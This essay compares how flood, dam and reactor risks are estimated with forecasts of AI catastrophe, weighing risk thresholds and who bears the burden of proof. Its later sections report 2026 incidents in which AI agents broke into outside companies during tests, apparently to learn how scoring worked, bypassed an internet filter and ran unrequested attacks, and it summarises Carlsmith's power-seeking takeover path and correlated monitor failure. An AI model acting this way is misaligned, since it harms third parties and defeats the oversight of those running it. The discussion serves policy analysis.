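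A good theory can make up for missing cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the estimates for asteroids, though nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and found how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any on record. They use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. They then read the probability of a catastrophe off the curve at that point. Dutch engineers do something similar with floods, since tide gauge records don't go back 10,000 years.

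For AI, the curve would have to describe technical progress and how governments respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this estimate far shakier than the asteroid calculation, and it does not address whether people would stay in control.

### Whether a forecaster's record helps

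Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can still ask for trust because of earlier successes. Narayanan and Kapoor test this idea with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports that probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. Each answers a separate set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing F score higher, an evaluator would need roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under another common rule, the Brier score. So many are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the other 99 hides the difference.

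Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overstates rare risks. I think this goes too far, because an evaluator could look only at the questions to which G answered 1 per cent. About 1,000 out of 100,000 questions would have that answer. G's answers imply that about ten of those 1,000 events will happen, but on average only five will. If G's forecasts were accurate, a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than one time in ten. A few thousand such questions would be enough to show that G overstates the risk.

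The same difficulty arises at the probabilities that safety standards use. An evaluator would need some 300 million comparable questions without a single disaster to show from a forecaster's record that events rated "1 in 100 million" happen no more often than that. A good record on other questions also may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That record would not lead anyone to prepare for a landing.

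Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates for AI are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives forecasters an incentive to estimate high, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance at all receives an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who is unsure therefore does better to report the upper end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and leave them out, because they think the burden of proof is on the people who call for restrictions.

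Tetlock's method for testing forecasters is to fix a measurable outcome and a deadline, then wait. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is everybody's death. He describes a newer project, whose members include Tetlock, in which AI forecasters give probabilities for a range of losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. Scientists reason similarly from small asteroids to large ones, but the approach works for AI only if small and large disasters have similar causes. A run of frauds and software failures, for example, might be poor evidence about the risk of a loss of control.

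### The case for using the numbers anyway

Forecasters reply that policymakers who stop using probabilities will still make the same judgements, but in vaguer words. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, and people interpret such words very differently.

Estimating probabilities also exposes inconsistencies. Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the power grid at 1 in 100. After such an attack, the official would raise the estimate for catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. These figures can't all be right, because they put the chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe at 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is higher than the official's estimate for catastrophe overall. An official who had only said "very unlikely" each time would not have noticed. The exercise also shows which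 events should change people's minds, and governments can usefully watch for those events even if everyone distrusts the final figure.

Forecasters can also point to successes with events that had no close precedent. Commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine until shortly before it did. The pooled forecast on the site Metaculus was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 45 per cent in late January, and it reached 70 per cent about two weeks before the invasion. That is a good argument for pooling judgements about events with a deadline and a steady supply of evidence, but a weak one for forecasting extinction, where the evidence is thin and the deadline may be a century away. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. When they reposted their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they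 wrote that quantifying forecasts is usually good and that Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

The reply does apply to one of their claims, that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting under the 2024 essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Another reader raises what seems to me a stronger objection to carrying the spending over to AI than anything in the essay itself. To decide what a measure is worth, a government needs to know what would happen without it. That is simple enough for an asteroid, which stays on course if nobody acts. AI companies, however, make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product, so it is hard to say what "no safety work" would look like, or how much a public programme adds.

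### What the sceptics would pay for

Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk from AI and still do some good if that risk is negligible. In AI as Normal Technology's autumn 2026 follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they write that societies badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes, above all pandemics and large-scale cyberattacks. A 2019 report by a panel that the World Health Organization and the World Bank convened warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at 1 to 2 dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations.

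This makes it harder to say what societies are willing to pay. If the Dutch sea defences are evidence of what people will give up to avoid a disaster, the neglect of pandemics presumably is too, and a critic could apply the pandemic example to AI instead. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the neglect as a failure, and suggest that voters reward relief more than preparation. But if governments can spend too little on a danger, they can also spend too much, so we can't infer what protection is worth from their budgets. Shulman and Thornley avoid some of this problem by starting from individual workers' choices.

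Narayanan and Kapoor also accept expected-utility calculations, which weigh each outcome by its probability, for biological risk. They object to using them for extinction by AI. The two sides could therefore agree on the method for most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's package, although its pandemic measures would cost about 90 dollars per American per year, far more than the figure of 1 to 2 dollars. They disagree most about the small share of spending that would go to AI. Even there, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI makes biological and cyber risks worse, but they would rather strengthen society's defences against those risks than rely on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend.

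A 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal reaches a similar view from the history of environmental alarm. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating what they see as real environmental risks from predictions of apocalypse, and they distrust single probabilities of doom for the same reasons. They ask people to trace the pathways to a catastrophe and examine the assumptions at each step. A dam engineer does much the same, but then multiplies the probabilities of the steps together.

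The Breakthrough writers use a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to show the problem with using extinction as the test. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, though a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. But it found that AI could plausibly cause extinction by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The writers wonder why an AI that could take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. They want governments and developers to concentrate on catastrophes short of extinction, especially those that people might cause by misusing AI.

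They are less convincing about accidents. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writers blame impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off, and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, and note that no comparable incident has involved a commercial model with reasonable safeguards. But the test damaged a company that had not agreed to take part. Aviation authorities would not let a manufacturer test a prototype to destruction over a town. The incident at least suggests that developers need rules for testing as well as for products.

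### The duty to show that a risk is tolerable

The liberal principle in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can also be used against developers. If the state may not justify restricting companies with a belief that reasonable people reject, it is unclear why companies may justify exposing the public to a danger with their own disputed belief that it is small. Whether or not the state restricts them, someone is acting on a disputed estimate, and the law can assign the burden of proof.

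Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that experts give two figures instead of one probability. Belief measures how far the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves it open. If there is hardly any evidence about AI catastrophe, belief in it is close to 0 and its plausibility is close to 1. Giving both figures makes it easier to see the choice of who should bear the burden of proof. With so little evidence, a regulator who has to prove danger before acting could not act, while a developer who has to prove safety before proceeding could not proceed.

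Other dangerous industries mostly put the burden on the developer. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk after weighing it against the technology's benefits. Companies then test their products against conditions the agencies set in advance, and reduce the risk where necessary. Public and independent inspectors check the product at the start and again later. AI companies, by contrast, largely govern themselves and make voluntary commitments. Behrens and Özcan's comparison supports copying this division of labour, but a regulator can't use it to choose the acceptable level of risk for AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asks countries in its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* to agree on that level together and to create national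 regulators to apply the resulting standards.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that companies shouldn't choose the acceptable level of risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy technical experts should only measure risk, and that representatives and regulators must decide how much of it people should bear, because that depends on public values. For nuclear power, he recommended limiting each person's annual risk of death to about 1 in 10,000, roughly the risk of everyday life, and setting a design target at least a thousand times stricter.

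Starr also thought that autocratic governments treat the social cost of an accident as proportional to the expected harm, which makes the decision almost automatic. This is awkward for defenders of the spending transfer, because they also multiply expected deaths by a fixed price. They can answer that the price comes from what ordinary people will pay, so the calculation includes public values. But that price reflects what people choose for themselves when they take a job, and they may want something different when a company exposes everyone to a danger.

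### How new thresholds could weaken old ones

Khlaaf and West want thresholds for AI, as long as legislatures, courts and civil society help to set them. They worry about thresholds AI companies write for themselves, particularly when armed forces use AI. Engineers already have demanding standards for equipment on which lives depend, and grade protective functions by "safety integrity level". At the lowest level, a function may fail up to 1 in 10 times it is needed, and at the strictest, no more than 1 in 10,000. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence, then has to show that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

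AI companies have adopted some of this vocabulary and changed its meaning. According to Khlaaf and West, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, although a safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target somebody else has already set. Other companies promise that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or how likely it may be. Officers who manage risk may see the familiar terms and assume that a system meets the familiar standards. They could then approve an AI military targeting system that would have failed the older tests. Since military and civilian standards influence each other, the looser practice could spread to policing or power stations. Khlaaf and West think that talk of an arms race with China and of speculative threats to human existence makes the looser practice easier to excuse.

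Their worry is well founded wherever AI replaces a component that already has a standard. A power station's protective system shouldn't get an easier test because it contains a language model. But a general model that its developer offers to the public has no existing standard for a new threshold to weaken. Khlaaf and West argue that nobody can assess a system's safety without specifying its use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not "vehicles" in general. Their argument works for a targeting system, but it helps less with the catastrophes that worry Russell, in which the danger comes from what a model can do across many uses.

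### From a tolerable risk to a test of capability

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models mostly decide whether to release them based on their capabilities. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving real help with a serious cyberattack, that triggers extra safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that nobody can tell whether such a threshold keeps people safe enough unless someone has said how much risk is acceptable. They would set a limit on risk, work out how a model could cause the harm, and then find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

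Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator lets a model raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power grid by no more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts think a competent group makes an attempt in one year out of 100 and succeeds 2 per cent of the time. A model that raised the success rate to 3 per cent would add 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The developer can then test whether the model improves an attacker's skills by that much. But if attempts happen once every ten years, the same model would add ten times the limit, and no test of the model would show that the analysts had underestimated how often attempts happen.

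Because of errors like this, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. Thresholds would still be of some use in that role, because a company that has set its limit in advance can't decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warned that companies may understate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest having regulators check the estimates and asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

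Existing standards offer little help in choosing the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability that different industries and countries accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. The probability ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. This 100,000-fold difference is strong evidence against carrying the limit over to AI, but not against carrying over the duty, since both countries still expect somebody to meet a limit.

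Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to set the limit by cost-benefit analysis, because the benefits of AI may not resemble those of any other industry. Maritime regulators have tried a similar approach, using a ratio from aviation that compares an activity's benefits with the deaths it causes. They measured the benefits by company revenue, which for AI would miss much of what it might contribute to science. Any such analysis also has to put a value on lives, so a regulator who rejects the value of a statistical life at first will probably need it, or something very like it, later.

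How strict the duty is also depends on what happens when a developer fails to meet it. If a developer who can't estimate the risk must stop, then on present evidence the duty comes close to a ban on the most advanced systems, which again raises Narayanan and Kapoor's question about justifying the burden. If the developer may carry on because the estimate was only one consideration among several, the public gets much less protection than a nuclear regulator provides. Nuclear regulators can fall back on detailed engineering rules when their probabilities are uncertain. AI regulators would need tests and safeguards they trust to serve the same purpose.

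| Premise | Willingness to pay carries over | It does not carry over | Only the duty carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of AI catastrophe are good enough to guide policy | Accepts, even if they are rough | Denies for extinction | Denies that they can decide policy alone; Koessler and colleagues let them inform it |
| Prices or ceilings for older hazards give a figure for AI | Accepts | Denies | Denies; a public authority must choose the figure |
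| Cost-benefit analysis is a sound way to choose protection | Shulman and Thornley accept; Russell's ceiling doesn't need it | Narayanan and Kapoor accept for pandemics, deny for AI extinction | Divided: Koessler and colleagues would use it; Khlaaf and West put public deliberation first |
| Developers must show that the risk is tolerable | Russell accepts; Shulman and Thornley don't need it | Denies if it means restricting AI because of extinction forecasts | Accepts |

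## How well the probabilities are known on each side

Engineers know the probabilities of floods and reactor accidents less well than critics of the transfer argument usually suppose. These critics contrast engineering estimates, which they say rest on long records and settled physics, with the figures for AI, which they regard as opinions. They are roughly right about AI, but engineers have no record of 10,000-year floods either, and some of their methods for filling that gap have failed badly.

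### A 10,000-year flood from a century of tides

*Improving 10^4-year surge level estimates* (Van den Brink, Können and colleagues, 2004) estimates the storm surge that occurs on average once in 10,000 years at Hoek van Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. A surge is the height by which a storm lifts the sea above the expected high tide. The estimate is based on the highest surge of each year from 1887 to 2004, 117 values in all, and extrapolates to about 85 times the length of that record. A common rule of thumb allows extrapolation to about four times the length.

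The extrapolation relies on a theorem about maxima. If the highest of a large number of similar values follows any stable pattern at all, the pattern belongs to a single family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(Y ≤ y) = exp{−[1 − θ(y − μ)/α]^(1/θ)}

Here Y is the highest surge of the year, and the left-hand side is the chance that it stays at or below y. The location μ is roughly the height of an ordinary year's highest surge, the scale α measures how much the years differ, and the shape θ determines how the curve bends for very rare surges. Analysts find the three values that best fit the record, set the probability to 0.9999, and solve for y:

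y ≈ μ + (α/θ) × (1 − 10,000^(−θ))

When θ is zero, this becomes μ + α × ln(10,000).

Most of the trouble comes from θ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 1.4 metres and α is 0.25 metres:

| Shape θ | 100-year surge | 10,000-year surge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 m | 2.9 m |
| 0 | 2.6 m | 3.7 m |
| −0.1 | 2.9 m | 5.2 m |

A century of tides contains about one 100-year surge, so it can hardly distinguish between these three curves. An engineer who assumes that θ is zero will build for 3.7 metres, the height that the sea would then exceed about once in 10,000 years. The sea will exceed it about once in 700 years if θ is −0.1, and about once in 100 billion years if θ is 0.1. The true probability could therefore be about 15 times the nominal one, even if the engineer has made no mistake.

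From the observed record, van den Brink and colleagues estimated a 10,000-year surge of 3.78 metres, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.9 to 6.4 metres. The interval runs from about the height of the 1953 flood's surge, 2.93 metres, to more than twice that height. The researchers knew of no physical process that would keep a surge below the upper end.

In *Uncertainties in extreme surge level estimates from observational records*, van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh tested the method by using a climate model to generate 7,540 storm seasons for Delfzijl, a port in the north-east of the country. They split these into 65 records of 116 years, the length of the port's real record. All 65 came from the same simulated climate, so they differed only by chance. Their estimates of the 10,000-year surge ranged from 4 to 20 metres, while the estimate from the whole simulation was 8.3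 metres. The researchers also saw hints of a separate class of rare and very violent storms, which no hundred-year record could rule out. The 2004 study, which used a more detailed weather model, found no sign of such storms among surges with return periods of up to 1,000 years.

Long simulations are now the main way to narrow these intervals. The 2004 study assembled 1,569 years of weather from archived seasonal forecasts, which shrank its interval for the 10,000-year surge from 3.5 metres to 0.8 metres. *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data* (De Valk and van den Brink, 2025) used more than 8,000 simulated years. It took only the shape of the curve from the simulation and the other two parameters from tide gauges, because a model that makes every storm 10 per cent too strong will still get the shape right. On average, this cut the uncertainty in the 10-million-year water level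 by a factor of 2.4. Engineers need estimates for such rare levels because the strictest Dutch norm is 1 in 1,000,000 and waves can cause a flood even at lower water levels.

This work depends on physics that meteorologists understand well. North Sea storms arise because the sun heats the equator more than the poles and the earth rotates, and weather models reproduce them reliably. The researchers still had to allow for errors in the model. They based this allowance, which they call crude, on a comparison of two sets of simulations.

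Roscoe (2009), in *Assessment of the still-water-level 1/10,000 years return values*, added the measurements from 1985 to 2007 to the Dutch estimates and found no significant change at five North Sea stations. The intervals are several metres wide, so 22 more years of data were unlikely to produce a significant change.

### Building for the largest possible flood

American engineers long avoided this extrapolation by not stating a frequency. For more than 75 years, they have designed dams whose failure would probably kill people to withstand the probable maximum flood, which would follow the heaviest rain they consider physically possible over the river basin. The United States has more than 16,000 such dams, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). To estimate the flood, engineers typically take the largest storms on record in the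 region, increase their moisture to the most the air could hold, place them over the basin and calculate the run-off. Nuclear power stations on rivers have usually had to withstand the same kind of flood.

The probable maximum flood has no stated probability. The NRC concedes that such estimates are "not explicitly quantified physically or probabilistically". Two dams that meet the standard may therefore have very different chances of being overwhelmed by a flood. The standard also depends on the assumption that rainfall has a natural limit that engineers can find, but storms have exceeded some published maxima. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) treat the probable maximum flood as one of a nearly infinite collection of possible floods. The Bureau of Reclamation draws flood curves down to 1 in 100 million per year and allows for floods larger than the probable maximum. In 2024 the National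 Academies recommended giving up the fixed limit and defining the maximum rainfall by an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded.

That change will make the standard more transparent, but it will also give dam engineers the same problem as the Dutch. The NRC puts the consensus limit for estimating flood frequencies at about 1 in 10,000 per year. Reclamation's guideline for a dam that could kill 1,000 people is 1 in 1,000,000 per year, a hundred times lower than that limit.

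The history of the probable maximum flood supports both sides of the argument over AI. Americans paid for very strong dams without knowing the probability of the floods they were guarding against, so not knowing the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't a sufficient reason to refuse to pay for protection. But they were following a rule to build for the worst flood that could happen, rather than one that set a maximum probability of failure. Building for the worst case is useful only if engineers can do it. For dams, the moisture that air can hold puts a rough limit on rainfall. Nobody has found a comparable limit on the harm from AI, short of everyone's death, so the same rule would in effect ban any system that might kill everyone.

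### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

Engineers did try to calculate the probability of a reactor accident. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power stations. Its team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American reactors, traced the sequences of failures that could melt the core, and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

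In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis told the NRC that it approved of the study's method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also found that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. Data on some failures were scarce, and the team had struggled to model human behaviour and single events that disable several safety systems at once. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and about half of its core melted.

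Power reactors around the world have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Apart from several cases of limited melting in early designs, they have had three accidents with severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years or so, or one damaged reactor per 4,000 reactor-years. We would have expected one accident in that time at the rate in the Reactor Safety Study, and two at the NRC's target of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years.

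Three accidents are too few to show that either figure is wrong. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year, which includes both figures. The worldwide record is worse than the predictions but compatible with them, so critics and defenders of nuclear power can both cite it. The two sides can also dispute which reactors to count. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design with no Western counterpart, and American reactors alone have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years.

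The operating record is too short to test much smaller probabilities. Russell derived his ceiling for AI from a meltdown rate of one in 10 million reactor-years. The world's 440 or so reactors would have to run for nearly 70,000 years without a meltdown to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that.

Reactor engineers do have plenty of data on individual parts, however. Pumps, valves and emergency generators fail often enough for operators to count the failures, so many of the probabilities in a reactor's risk assessment come from measurement. The weak point is usually the assumption about how failures combine. Suppose each of two generators fails to start 1 time in 100. Both fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 time in 200 if the second fails in half the cases where the first does. Testing each generator separately would give the same results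 either way.

### Fukushima and the earthquake maps

At Fukushima the common cause was a tsunami. The earthquake of 11 March 2011, with a magnitude of about 9, sent waves of roughly 14 metres into the station. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. The water disabled nearly all of the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, based on a government panel's view that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench. Managers doubted that premise and asked for more study. Better knowledge of the probability would have helped, and so would a rule for what to do when experts disagree.

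Japan's seismic hazard maps had also underrated the danger on that stretch of coast. The seismologists Stein, Geller and Liu argued in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (2012) that such maps are themselves flawed, since the 2008 Sichuan and 2010 Haiti earthquakes had also struck places rated as fairly safe. Hanks, Beroza and Toda replied in the same year that critics had misunderstood what the maps are for. A map typically shows the strength of shaking that has a given chance of being exceeded over some decades. If that chance is 10 per cent in 50 years, about a tenth of all places should see stronger shaking in that time, so a few surprises don't refute the map.

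The reply is correct, but it also means that proving a bad map wrong could take decades. The seismologists had also made an identifiable mistake before the 2011 earthquake. They had assumed that this part of the fault couldn't produce an earthquake much above magnitude 8, but the 2011 earthquake released at least ten times as much energy as one of that size. Like the engineers who looked for the heaviest possible rain, they had too short a record to find the true maximum.

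### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of past cases to extrapolate from, so most of them collect opinions. The best-known early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on questions that resolve within a year or two. They debated for months and could win money for persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a gap that the debate barely narrowed.

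One of the tournament's shorter-term questions provides a small test of both groups. It asked when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts put it at 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached the standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is some reason to distrust their lower figure for extinction, though forecasters who misjudged progress in mathematics could still be right about whether people will stay in control of AI.

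In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the risk from past frequencies instead of opinion. He collected reference classes for the arrival of AI that surpasses people in general ability, and asked how often members of each class had led to extinction. Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance that such AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The high estimates come mostly from the effect of newly intelligent species on other animals, since many large mammals died out soon after people arrived. The low estimates come from other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and supernovae.

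Freitas-Groff also used inventions that people once feared. None has caused extinction, so the frequency is zero, and he needed a starting assumption about how likely extinction was to get a usable estimate. Under the assumption he chose, the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless ones. That is about 0.6 per cent with 80 inventions on the list and about 6 per cent with seven, so the answer depends on how many inventions somebody thinks were frightening enough to include. He calls the exercise rough but defends it as a starting point that at least shows which analogy a pessimist or an optimist is relying on. It does, but a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to test a ceiling.

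A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. For each of 24 risks that they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm it might cause within five years. Harm was catastrophic if it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to rights or democracy.

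If governments and organisations carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest average estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the design of weapons, and 21 per cent for people using AI for cyberattacks and weapons. If governments and organisations took pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

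These figures are far higher than the tournament's partly because the definition of catastrophe is much broader. It includes a million deaths, but also a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, which single hurricanes have exceeded in the United States. At 10 million dollars per statistical life, a million deaths come to 10 trillion dollars, a hundred times that loss. Saeri and colleagues note that when the tournament asked about catastrophes that kill some 800 million people, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. They still conclude that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many existing risk frameworks. That is plainly true for a million deaths, but the experts weren't asked how much of their 10 per cent was for mass deaths and how much for financial losses.

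The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows how far the average might have moved if a different group of similar experts had answered. It doesn't account for the possibility that all of them could be wrong in the same direction. The interval that the tide record alone gives for the 10,000-year surge at Hoek van Holland is much wider, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the flood interval estimates how far the true height of the sea may lie from the calculated one. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers, and that participants rated only the risks in their own fields.

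### What the incidents of 2026 add

Since July 2026 forecasters have had some actual events to count. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test joined a break-in at Hugging Face. It concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet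 curbs* (2026).

The incidents show that agents can break out of a test and harm third parties, which sceptics could previously call speculative. It is harder to estimate a frequency from them, because outsiders don't know how many comparable runs there were in which nothing went wrong. It is also unclear what counts as one event. The 700 agents exchanged messages and worked together, so they are closer to one event than to 700, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause.

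A test by the UK AI Security Institute measured real frequencies over a known number of trials. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. But these figures come from a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

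Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem of learning from accidents that almost happened. Since 1979 the NRC has examined events at American reactors, such as a failed pump or a loss of outside power, and calculated for each the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in 1,000,000. Analysts can then estimate how often to expect core damage from events that stopped short of it:

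expected accidents per year = sum over all types of precursor of (number per year × chance that one leads to an accident)

The incidents of 2026 give a first rough estimate of how many happen per year, but nobody has measured the chance that one leads to a catastrophe. If ten happen in a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000,000, which would satisfy the floor in Reclamation's dam guidelines. A reactor engineer can calculate the corresponding chance because the remaining safety systems are known and their failure rates have been measured. For AI, somebody would have to work out whether an agent breaking into a company to look at a scoring system is a step towards the deaths of a million people, and if so, what else would have to go wrong.

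### Risk models for AI

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to lay out such a path in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided it into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, given the ones before:

1. People can build AI systems that plan, act strategically and surpass humans at important tasks (65 per cent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
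3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until people have permanently lost control (40 per cent).
6. The loss of control amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about a 5 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, an estimate he later raised to more than 10 per cent. The calculation has the same form as the Bureau of Reclamation's for a leaking dam, but every factor in it is a judgement. Reviewers who used the same steps reached totals from less than 0.001 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Breaking the problem into steps helped them see where they disagreed, but they had little evidence to settle those disagreements.

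More recent modellers want to use measurements in the causal chain. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as both describing the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and severe each outcome is. It describes the practice as "still in its infancy" for AI. Published scenarios mostly cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely the entire path to the harm. Published measurements mostly cover what a model can do. A score on a hacking test is one input to a risk model, which also requires the number of attackers, their choice of targets and the strength of the defences.

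Touzet and colleagues also criticise existing estimates for neglecting the dependence between steps. AI systems can fail together, like the two generators. For example, a developer might use one model to do a task and a second to monitor the first. If both were trained in similar ways, the flaw that makes the first misbehave may also make the second miss the misbehaviour. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

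A comparison of five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, found that engineers in all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees that certain failures can't occur. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they don't design a model's internal parts and instead let training set billions of numbers. This difference is deeper than the lack of a record of past failures, because an engineer who has never seen a particular dam fail can still use its drawings to calculate the load at which a wall would crack.

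Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that the trouble starts even earlier, because nobody can list the catastrophes to which the probabilities would apply. They start with a standard insurance formula:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The total loss in a period depends on the number of events and the loss from each one. An insurer can estimate both for house fires. For AI, there are some possible events that nobody has thought of yet, so even a perfect calculation of the rest would leave them out.

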